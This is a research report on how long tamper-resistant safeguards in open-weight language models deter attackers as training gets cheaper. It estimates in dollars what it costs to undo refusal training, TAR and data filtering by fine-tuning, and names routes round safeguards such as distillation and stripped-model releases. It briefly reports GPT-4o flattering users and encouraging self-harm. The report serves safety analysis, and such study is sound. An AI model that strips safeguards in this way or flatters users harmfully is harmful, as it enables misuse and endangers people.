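# How Long Cost-Raising Safeguards Against AI Misuse Last as Training Gets Cheaper

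## What a cost-raising safeguard is and when it deters

Developers of AI models build in safeguards to keep people from using the models for serious harm, such as attacks on computer networks or work on biological weapons. A cost-raising safeguard makes harmful use more expensive but not impossible. The attacker needs more computing power ("compute" for short), data or money before the model will help. How much this protects depends on the price of training an AI model to a given level of ability, which falls every year. An attacker who cannot afford to get past a safeguard today may be able to in a few years, so such a safeguard should be judged by how long it lasts and against whom.

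### Why the safeguard has to sit in the weights

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. Training means adjusting these weights. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of general text, images or audio, and an algorithm changes the weights a little whenever the model gets something wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers measure the compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

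Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, such as radiological images or sample conversations in which the model refuses dangerous requests. It changes the same weights as the original training by much the same method, but it costs far less because the model already has its language and general knowledge. Developers usually teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it, so someone who holds the weights can fine-tune it to comply instead.

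The deciding factor is therefore who holds the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers and lets customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download the trained weights of an open-weight model, run them and train them further. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, has pointed out that users run such models on their own or rented machines, which limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse. It gives the example of the French company Mistral, which released Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls it.

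The developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, filter requests and answers, watch for patterns of abuse, close accounts and, as a last resort, switch the model off. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews the customer checks, restrictions on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where the model runs that an earlier framework recommended for models of intermediate risk. All of these depend on the developer controlling the interface between user and model, and it loses that control when it releases the model openly. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, but users can run the model without it.

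The only remaining safeguards are those the developer trained into the weights. The developer may have trained the model to refuse harmful requests, tried to make it forget a subject it had learned (unlearning), or removed dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learned it (data filtering).

Nobody can recall or update these protections after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which stops some casual users,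 but copies already downloaded keep working. Any estimate of how long a safeguard will last therefore has to account for attack methods improving and compute getting cheaper while the safeguard stays as it was at release.

### Blocking an attacker and charging one

Access controls and monitoring by a provider are safeguards that block misuse, though imperfectly. People find wordings that get past a hosted model's refusals, and Tse and colleagues note that the fine-tuning services some providers sell can also override a closed model's guardrails. But the provider can notice the abuse, close the gap and ban the account, so an attacker with more money does not automatically succeed.

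When a safeguard is built into open weights, nobody responds to an attack, so the attacker can keep training in private until the money runs out. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the most a developer can hope for is to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". If they are right, every safeguard in open weights is cost-raising, whatever its designers intended, and the only question is how much it costs to undo. Researchers measure this either as tamper resistance, which is how much further training the safeguard withstands before the capability returns, or as recovery cost, which is how much the attacker must spend to restore the capability.

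Raising the price as a deliberate aim goes back to 2022. Mitchell, Henderson and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, presented the idea at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, and Henderson and colleagues developed it in a longer version that November, with the subtitle "Increasing the Costs of Harmful Dual Uses in Foundation Models". Their starting point was economic. Large open models cut the cost of building almost any application, and they cut it for harmful applications as much as for good ones. The authors wanted to take the discount away from the harmful ones only. They called this task blocking: train the model so that it adapts well to the tasks its developers want and badly to a task they want to prevent. (In spite of the name, it is a way of raising costs. The attacker can still get there by paying.)

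During training, their method simulates an adversary fine-tuning the model for the harmful task and adjusts the weights so that this fine-tuning gains little. In the experiment, the permitted task was recognising people's professions from short texts, and the blocked task was identifying their gender. The method largely prevented the blocked task without damaging the permitted one. The model was tiny and the blocked task was a harmless stand-in, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the method would work on a large model against a determined attacker. The paper's more lasting contribution is its measure of success, which splits the attacker's cost into data and compute and compares both with the cost of starting from an untrained model with random weights. The safeguard fully succeeds when the adversary gains nothing by starting from the protected model instead.

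### The condition for deterrence

A cost-raising safeguard deters an attacker as long as the attacker's cheapest route to the dangerous capability costs more than the attacker can spend. Deterrence therefore depends on the attacker's budget, and the recovery cost alone can't determine it, because the attacker may have a cheaper way around the safeguard.

Two attackers will serve as examples, one with $10,000 to spend on compute and the other with $1 million. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) sorts attackers into tiers by what real operations have cost, in 2026 dollars. The $10,000 attacker belongs in the tier from $1,000 to $50,000, along with the men who tried to bomb German trains in 2006 and the man who tried in 2009 to bring down an airliner with a bomb in his underwear. Of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and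 2013, nearly all cost $50,000 or less. The $1 million attacker is at the border between the tier that contains the September 11 attacks (roughly $900,000) and the one that contains the campaigns of the ransomware group Conti.

Zhang's figures cover whole operations, though, while the two example budgets cover only compute. An attacker with $1 million to spend on compute, before paying for people, premises or materials, is better funded than almost all of those plots. That is still far less money than a state has, or than the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had, whose sarin programme cost about $69 million.

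Either attacker has four routes to choose from.

- Undo the safeguard. The attacker downloads the protected model and fine-tunes it until the capability comes back, at a price equal to the recovery cost. This is the only price of the four that the safeguard's designer can set.
- Train from scratch. The attacker ignores the protected model and trains a new one to the same capability. The price is the from-scratch cost.
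- Distil. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. The teacher can be a closed model that answers through its ordinary interface, so the attacker never needs its weights. The provider's filters do stand in the way if the answers the student needs are themselves dangerous.
- Wait for an unguarded model. Some other developer may release a model of equal ability without the safeguard, an escape that Henderson and colleagues had already seen. The delay to allow for is the open-model lag, the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and in a downloadable one, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at only several months.

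Unguarded models can also come from people other than developers. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. A safeguard with a recovery cost of $200,000 is twenty times over budget for the example attacker with $10,000, but once someone with $1 million breaks it and shares the copy, the first attacker only has to download it. When better-funded people are likely to want a capability and pass it on, the recovery cost should therefore be compared with their budget.

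### Why the from-scratch cost is a ceiling

Suppose two attackers, one with $10,000 and one with $1 million, want a capability that costs $500,000 to train from scratch, leaving aside distillation and other people's models. A safeguard that costs $300 to undo stops neither of them, and one that costs $50,000 to undo stops only the attacker with $10,000. If a research breakthrough raised the cost of undoing the safeguard to $5 million, the attacker with $1 million couldn't pay it but could still train a new model for $500,000. Raising the cost of undoing a safeguard above $500,000 therefore deters no additional attackers.

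This limit applies to any safeguard, because an attacker who trains a model from scratch never uses the protected weights. A perfect safeguard cancels all the help that the release gives an attacker, but it cannot make the capability harder to reach than if the developer had never released the model. Distillation and unguarded releases can lower the limit further, but they depend on what other people publish or sell, whereas anyone with enough compute, data and skill can train from scratch.

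Real safeguards probably stay well below the ceiling, which is the cost of training a model from scratch. To reach it, the developer would have to make the weights worthless as a starting point for the harmful task while keeping them useful for everything else. That is difficult because dangerous skills overlap heavily with ordinary ones. A model that lacks only the hazardous part of virology retains its abilities in English, experimental reasoning and general biology, so an attacker who starts from it doesn't have to pay to train them.

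Some models are so cheap to train, even when new, that a flawless safeguard could add little to an attacker's costs. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. It took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 in the same year. They expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but specialised biological tools may be an exception.

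### Why the ceiling falls

Pilz and colleagues also supply the simplest model of what happens to the ceiling over time. An investment of *i* dollars buys a number of operations, *b*, and the operations produce a model with performance *p*:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

The hardware function, f_h, gives the number of operations a given sum of money buys. The algorithm function, f_a, gives the performance a given number of operations yields, provided there is enough training data. Performance is something directly measurable, such as a language model's error in predicting text. A capability is something an AI system can do in the world, and in this theoretical model the system gains it once performance passes some threshold.

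Both functions improve with time, so the same investment gives better performance each year. This is the performance effect. Reaching a given level of performance also takes less investment each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Their example is an image classifier with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

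To measure the access effect, this report uses the annual cost decline, *r*, which is the factor by which the dollar cost of a fixed capability falls each year. It combines growth in hardware price-performance (the number of operations a dollar buys) with algorithmic progress (the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability). The form of algorithmic progress most relevant to an attacker is catch-up progress, which is measured on models that repeat what others have already achieved. If *r* is 3, a capability that costs $900,000 to train now would cost $300,000 in a year.

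The access effect erodes cost-raising safeguards. The dangerous capability is fixed, so its from-scratch cost falls by the factor *r* every year, and no safeguard can add more than that cost. The recovery cost also falls, because fine-tuning runs on the same chips as pretraining and cheaper hardware directly lowers its price. Better algorithms are less certain to lower the recovery cost, since a discovery that makes pretraining more efficient need not make a particular safeguard easier to undo.

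The performance effect favours large developers. Pilz and colleagues imagine three actors: a company that spends heavily to advance the frontier, a firm with a moderate budget and an individual with very little. As efficiency improves, the company reaches a given capability first, the firm later and the individual last. By the time the individual reaches it, the company has a stronger model. Large developers therefore tend to encounter dangerous capabilities before anyone else does, which gives them and governments time to prepare. They can also use their stronger models for defence, for instance to find and fix software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models.

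That lead does not keep X itself expensive, and it is less useful in some fields than in others. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model would easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a slightly weaker one. The lead also shrinks if performance approaches a ceiling, because further investment then hardly improves the result and the followers catch up.

The three-actor story makes three simplifying assumptions, which Pilz and colleagues state and then relax. First, it holds every actor's spending constant, although the leaders have raised theirs much faster than others, which widens the gap. Second, it gives everyone the same algorithms at the same time, although frontier companies increasingly keep theirs secret. To the extent that they succeed, an attacker's costs fall more slowly than the leaders' do. Third, it lets each actor use only models it has trained.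 An open release breaks this assumption, because the individual can start from weights that a large developer has already paid to train instead of waiting for training to get cheaper. The access effect then determines how fast the ceiling falls, while the protection on the day of release depends on how far the recovery cost is below that ceiling.

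## Measuring what it costs to undo a safeguard today

Researchers who test a safeguard against fine-tuning usually report how many training steps it withstood. In each step, the model processes a batch of text and the training algorithm adjusts the weights once. A step costs more with a larger batch or a larger model, so comparing a step count with an attacker's budget requires converting it into dollars first.

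### From steps to dollars

Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Multiplying the number of steps by the number of tokens in each step gives the total amount of fine-tuning text, *D*. For a model with *P* parameters, the compute is then roughly

C = 6 × P × D

The 6 is there because a model performs about two operations per parameter to process a token, and the algorithm needs about four more to work out how the weights should change. Dividing the compute by the speed of a chip gives chip-hours, and multiplying those by the rental price gives dollars:

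cost = C ÷ (3,600 × s) × h

Here *s* is the number of operations per second a chip actually performs during training, which is well below the advertised maximum, and *h* is the hourly price of renting the chip.

The attacker's compute as a share of pretraining compute is even easier to find. If the attacker trains on D tokens and the developer pretrained the model on D_pre tokens, the share is about D ÷ D_pre, since the number of parameters is the same and cancels out. This share shows how far the cost of recovery falls below the cost of training from scratch, which is the most any safeguard can add.

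*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes its training runs in enough detail to put numbers into the formulas. The team trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One run took 3.14 × 10^22 FLOP and 15,632 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about five days on 128 chips. That is nearly 40% more compute than the formula predicts, mainly because the team repeated some calculations to save memory. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, training one such model from scratch costs about $47,000.

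The $3 price per chip-hour is a round number, and a reader with a real quote can scale every figure below in proportion. The researchers' own spending gives a rough upper limit. They did all their pretraining under a $476,000 contract, and the models they released took about 68,000 chip-hours, so they paid at most about $7 per chip-hour, and less if the contract also covered trial runs.

### Refusal training

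Refusal training is the cheapest safeguard to undo. According to O'Brien and colleagues, safety fine-tuning and similar methods applied after pretraining have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. A high estimate of 100 steps, at 30,500 tokens per step (the average in their tests), comes to about 3 million tokens and 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. One chip would finish in about four minutes at the speed of their pretraining run. Even if the attacker's setup ran five times slower, the fine-tuning would cost about a dollar.

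*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of them with extra defences, could resist nine kinds of tampering. An automated grader scored the models' answers to harmful requests for harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing they were. The researchers counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker. All 21 models failed, with the most effective attack on each raising its harmfulness score above 0.74.

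Hossain and colleagues made 40 attempts to find the best version of each attack. At $1 per attempt, an attacker who needed as many would pay $40. That makes no difference to the example attacker with $10,000, let alone the one with $1 million.

In preliminary tests by Hossain and colleagues, larger models were no safer. They raised the harmfulness score of a 32-billion-parameter model to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. In a second family, the score reached 0.93 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.83 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Larger models take more computation per token, so if the number of steps stays the same, undoing the refusals of a model ten times the size costs about $10 instead of $1.

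Many attackers don't have to pay even that. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. For a popular model, the recovery cost of refusal training is therefore often just the cost of downloading one of these modified versions.

### TAR

Several research groups have tried to make trained-in safeguards harder to reverse. One approach, used for the self-destructing models of 2022, is to simulate the attacker during training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) extended it to modern language models with a method called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance.

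TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning. The training program simulates a fine-tuning attack on the model and measures how well the safeguard has survived. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same kind of attack would do less damage, while penalising changes that harm the model's ordinary abilities. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

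λ_TR × (average of L_TR over simulated attacks on θ) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

L_TR is large when the safeguard fails after an attack, L_retain is large when the model loses useful abilities, and the two λ values weight these terms. A developer could make a model perfectly resistant by replacing its weights with random numbers, so a resistance test means little unless the model's remaining abilities are also tested.

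The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Earlier work had tried to make the attacker's training error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on a language model, the error rose sharply during the first few steps of the simulated attack, then fell, and the attacker recovered quickly. A test of only those first few steps would have wrongly suggested that the safeguard worked. The researchers got better results by training the model to be as uncertain as possible about the forbidden material, which eventually held the attacker back for the whole simulated run.

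In the 2024 version of their paper, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues tested TAR against up to 28 attacks, some as long as 5,000 steps, and wrote in the abstract that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They changed "thousands" to "hundreds" in the version they published under the same title at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025.

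Other researchers found it weaker still. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to compare their own method with TAR because TAR was expensive and delicate. They cite two earlier evaluations in which TAR did poorly against fine-tuning and left models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. One of these, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, uses TAR as a case study in how tests of durability go wrong and cautions against relying too much on such methods in their current state.

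Hossain and colleagues tested the TAR model released by its inventors. The highest harmfulness score their attacks could produce was 0.12 lower than for the same model without TAR, so TAR gave some protection. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the general knowledge test, against about 0.45 for the original. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. When they applied TAR to three models themselves, it slightly lowered the average harmfulness score of one and had no effect on the other two.

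In the same paper, some defences did stop a weak attack. The researchers limited the attack to 64 steps and very little harmful material, then tuned two defences to withstand it. One of them, Booster, cut a model's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, neither defence kept the score below 0.82 on any model. Such a defence might help when a customer weakens a safeguard by accident, but a determined attacker will train for longer.

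Hossain and colleagues also cite an observation from Casper's review of the field that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best result confirmed by others' tests is several hundred. The difference in dollars is small. If 100 steps cost $1, 500 steps cost $5 and 5,000 steps cost $50. Even if the original claim for TAR had held up, TAR would have stopped neither of the example attackers.

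### Deep Ignorance

Data filtering should be harder to undo than refusal training or TAR. A model that has learned a subject and then been trained not to reveal it still has the knowledge in its weights, and a little fine-tuning can bring it back. If filtering kept the model from learning the subject at all, the attacker has to teach it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Their filter checks each pretraining document against a list of about 6,000 terms and keeps those with fewer than two matches, which are almost 92% of the total. The strictest version removes all the rest, while a milder version uses a small language model to select which of them to keep. Even the most compute-intensive version added only 0.83% to training compute.

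The filter worked as intended. On difficult multiple-choice questions about the filtered subjects, where guessing gives 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models scored 34% to 37%. In a harder format that doesn't let the model compare the answers, the filtered models scored close to what guessing would give. Their average score on tests of general ability stayed within two percentage points of the unfiltered model's.

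The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on biology text for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted at the end of this training, which the researchers estimate was more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining can withstand. They also tested whether harmless fine-tuning on unrelated text would bring the knowledge back. It quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject, but it did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

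The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. That costs $102 at $3 per chip-hour, or about $200 at $6. The attack used 0.055% as many tokens as pretraining.

Measured in chip-hours, the share is four times larger, about 0.22% (34 out of 15,632), although an H200 is at least as fast as an H100. Small training jobs often use their chips inefficiently, which could explain the difference. The researchers also ran the attack four times, and the 17 hours they report could be the total for all four runs. Each run would then have taken 8.5 chip-hours and cost about $25, and the two shares would agree almost exactly. The $102 may therefore be too high for a single run.

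To make the reported results comparable, the table shows what each attack would cost if every attacker fine-tuned the same 6.9-billion-parameter model, with steps of the same size and at the same speed.

| Resistance | Tokens | FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost at $3 an hour | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps (generous for refusal training) | 3 million | 1.3 × 10^17 | 0.34 | $1 | 0.0006% |
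| 500 steps (TAR, 2025 claim of "hundreds") | 15 million | 6.3 × 10^17 | 1.7 | $5 | 0.003% |
| 5,000 steps (TAR, longest test in 2024) | 153 million | 6.3 × 10^18 | 17 | $51 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 steps (filtering, O'Brien and colleagues) | 305 million | 1.3 × 10^19 | 34 | $102 | 0.06% |

The last row differs from the others because the researchers stopped the attack on the filtered models while the safeguard was still holding. The $102 is therefore a lower bound on the cost of continuing this kind of attack until it works. The experiment doesn't show whether the knowledge would have come back after 11,000 steps or after a million.

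The bound applies only to the attacks that the researchers tried, though. An attacker will use the cheapest method that works, and O'Brien and colleagues think other attacks would likely be more effective against their models than the ones they tried. If someone finds a much more efficient one, the true recovery cost could be below $102.

Suppose that nobody does. To stop the attacker with $10,000, the safeguard would have to withstand about 100 times as much fine-tuning as in the test, or about a million steps and 30 billion tokens. To give three years of protection, it would have to withstand even more at the start, because the price of compute falls in the meantime. No safeguard on this model could stop the attacker with $1 million, who can train an equally capable model from scratch for $47,000.

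O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is little training, since anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at very small extra cost. They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be getting good training data, and the $102 doesn't include the cost of that data.

An attacker who already has the right documents may not need to train the model at all. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well, even though they had never been trained on the subject. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

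How serious this loophole is depends on the documents. The paper notes that someone who can find a text with a search tool could also read it without the model's help. The loophole therefore probably matters less for facts that anyone can look up, which give an attacker little advantage anyway. It is more worrying when the attacker has the documents but lacks the training to understand them, because the filtered model still has its general ability to read and explain.

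### Token-level filtering and the effect of model size

O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents from the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens, so a long article with two sentences about a drug trial can stay in the data without those sentences. They didn't have the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in and aimed for a model that knows little medicine but still knows biology. They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

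The method has two versions. In masking, the model sees the medical tokens, but the training algorithm never rewards it for predicting them. In removal, a placeholder also replaces them, so the model doesn't see them either. Both versions did less damage to the model's biology ability than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. That makes sense, because only about half the tokens in the documents the filter flagged were medical.

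The result that has the most striking number is the compute slowdown. To calculate it, Rathi and Radford took a filtered model trained with compute C_f and measured its error in predicting medical text. They then estimated C_b, the compute at which an unfiltered model would make the same error. The slowdown is

slowdown = C_f ÷ C_b

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The model with token removal was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. The slowdown was greater for large models than for small ones.

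The 7,000-fold slowdown measures how badly a model learns medicine from text with the medicine taken out. It doesn't mean that an attacker would have to spend 7,000 times as much, because he has no reason to use such text. He downloads the filtered model and fine-tunes it on ordinary medical writing, from which it can learn at a normal rate.

In a separate experiment, Rathi and Radford measured how much training an attacker would need to undo each safeguard. They fine-tuned each model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did, and counted the tokens this took. They compared the results with RMU, a leading unlearning method that disrupts the model's internal representation of a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned model. The model trained with masking needed 3 times as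 many, and the one trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.

A factor of 13 is useful, but the cost it multiplies is small. If undoing an unlearning method costs $5, undoing a safeguard 13 times as strong costs $65. The 1.5-fold advantage for document filtering is hard to reconcile with the factor of more than ten that O'Brien and colleagues report. The two teams used different models and subjects, and they compared filtering with different safeguards. Rathi and Radford also trained the model until it had caught up completely, whereas O'Brien and colleagues measured how much it had learned by a fixed point. A multiplier from either paper probably shouldn't be applied to another model without a new test.

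In the recovery experiment, the attacker needed a smaller share of a model's pretraining compute to undo each safeguard as models got larger. This share fell fastest for unlearning. Undoing a safeguard can still cost more money on a larger model, because its pretraining compute is much larger.

Rathi and Radford trained each model on an amount of text suited to its size, so the number of tokens (*D*) grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters (*P*). Pretraining compute is 6 × *P* × *D*, so it grows roughly with the square of *P*. From the smallest model to the largest, *P* increases about 30-fold and pretraining compute about 900-fold. The recovery cost is a share of pretraining compute, so it rises with model size unless that share falls by more than a factor of about 900.

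If the attacker needed the same number of tokens at every model size, the share would fall 30-fold and the cost would rise 30-fold. For the cost to stay level, the largest model would have to relearn medicine from a thirtieth of the text that the smallest one needs. Larger models learn more from each example, so the number of tokens may well fall somewhat. I still expect the absolute cost to rise with size, though more slowly than the cost of pretraining.

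Scaled up from the runs of O'Brien and colleagues, the cost of training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens would be about $1.2 million, 26 times the cost of training their model. Fine-tuning it on 305 million tokens would cost about $1,000, only ten times as much as fine-tuning theirs. The ceiling is now slightly above the budget of the attacker with $1 million, so a perfect safeguard would stop both example attackers. But both could afford to undo a safeguard that gives way after 305 million tokens.

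### How far to trust the measurements

All these experiments use stand-ins for the dangerous capability. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. A model can score 46% on the original set by always choosing the longest answer, and three language models answered almost a third of the questions correctly when shown only the possible answers. The researchers removed those questions for their main tests, so their results are a more trustworthy measure of knowledge, but they still don't show whether a model could help someone carry out a long and difficult project.

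This could bias the measured recovery cost in either direction. A model might relearn enough facts to pass the test but remain useless in a laboratory, in which case the real cost is higher. The real cost could also be lower, because an attacker may need only one narrow part of the subject. Rathi and Radford counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model on medical text in general, and someone with a narrower aim could stop sooner.

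The models are also small. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their models once the models scored above 50% on the original questions, and they acknowledge that other models of the same size are more capable. Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters. They warn that the trend in favour of filtering might reverse in much larger models, which could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses or from a handful in the prompt.

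Filtering's effectiveness also depends on how well the developer does it. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made their filter much less effective, and that starting to filter 40% of the way through training weakened it about tenfold. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has worked for broad areas of science, but that it did little in one test on OpenAI's gpt-oss and has failed for some narrow scientific topics. It also seems to do little against general tendencies such as toxic language or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because such behaviour, unlike a technical fact, doesn't depend on precise knowledge from a few documents. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering works for hacking, where attack and defence draw on much the same skills.

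The most direct challenge to these measurements comes from Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026). In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, they argued from experiments on the Deep Ignorance models that the resistance measured after filtering may not reflect missing knowledge, so the true recovery cost could be lower than measured.

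## Estimating how fast a fixed capability gets cheaper to train

The cost of training a capability from scratch limits how much cost any safeguard can add, and it falls as training methods improve. Estimates of how fast it falls range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year. If chip prices stayed constant, a capability that costs $1 million to train today would cost about $110,000 in two years at the low rate and less than $300 at the high rate.

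These rates measure algorithmic progress. *AI software progress*, a running survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses the term to cover better data and training techniques as well as better algorithms. That broad definition suits this estimate because a given drop in training cost helps an attacker equally, whichever of these caused it.

To measure the rate, researchers need to know how much compute was used to train equally capable models from different years. The most direct way is to repeat an old result with new methods. Hernandez and Brown did this for image classifiers in 2020, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues recount in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They found that matching AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute than it originally had, or about 1.7 times less each year. For language models, researchers mostly rely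 on statistical analysis of models that developers trained for other reasons, and the estimated rate depends heavily on what they hold fixed.

### The baseline from text prediction

Ho and colleagues held fixed a model's error in predicting text. They used about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They started from a known scaling law, which gives the error *L* of a model with *P* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

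L = E + A ÷ P^α + B ÷ D^β

*E* is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to data. The team then replaced *P* and *D* with "effective" amounts that grow every year:

P_eff = P × exp(g_P × t)

D_eff = D × exp(g_D × t)

Here *t* is the time in years, and *g_P* and *g_D* are the annual growth rates in the effectiveness of each parameter and each token as methods improve. Compute is proportional to *P* × *D*, so the growth rates add, and the compute needed for a given error halves every ln 2 ÷ (*g_P* + *g_D*) years.

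The researchers compared about 90 versions of this equation and kept the one that best predicted models left out of the fit. It gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3, and is usually rounded to 3.

This is the standard historical figure, but it leaves out everything developers do to a model after pretraining, which has become much more important since 2023. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining error doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from rewards to do tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the post includes the pretraining error of each Claude generation.

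Models can improve on benchmarks with little or no improvement in text prediction, the older measure. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the post, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining error of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower pretraining error than its o3 model, but scored 137 against o3's 149.

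### From benchmark scores to a yearly rate

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, held fixed a model's general performance on tests instead. The difficulty is that no single test works for long. Early models all fail a hard test, later models all pass an easy one, and neither result separates good models from better ones. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale with the equation

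score = σ(α × (C − D))

*C* is the model's capability (in the cost formula above, it was compute), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores on it rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models had scores on several of the same benchmarks, the 1,324 available scores were enough to estimate *C* for every model and *D* and α for every benchmark together.

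The next step relates capability to training compute, *F*:

C = k × log F + b

The slope *k* measures how much capability a developer gains by using more compute with the same methods. The researchers call the intercept *b* algorithmic quality. A model with a higher *b* needs less compute to reach the same *C*.

Compute and methods usually improve together, which makes their effects hard to separate. To separate them, the researchers estimated *k* only within families of models that share a recipe. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta's open-weight Llama series, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168.

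With *k* in hand, they calculated *b* for every other model. Among the most capable models of their time, it rose by 0.297 a year. To turn this into a saving in compute, suppose that an old model and a new one have the same capability:

k × log F_old + b_old = k × log F_new + b_new

Rearranging gives

F_old ÷ F_new = exp((b_new − b_old) ÷ k)

For one year, that is exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. The same capability takes about a sixth of the compute a year later.

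The estimate of 6 is fragile because it depends exponentially on *k*, which was estimated from only twelve models. The original Llama family gives a rate of 5 and Llama 2 gives 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues (2025) were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. With the statistical error for each family included, the estimates range from 1 (no progress) to 50.

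They also calculated the rate for the models with the highest *b* at any given time, which are the most efficient models regardless of size. Their compute needs fell about 9-fold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. This rate is closer to an attacker's situation, because the most capable model of the day may have been trained wastefully on a huge budget, and someone who wants to reproduce its abilities cheaply would copy a more efficient recipe.

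Both figures exclude models known to be distilled from others, because a student model's compute total doesn't include the compute used to train its teacher. But an attacker who distilled an existing model wouldn't have to pay to train the teacher, and the figures miss this saving.

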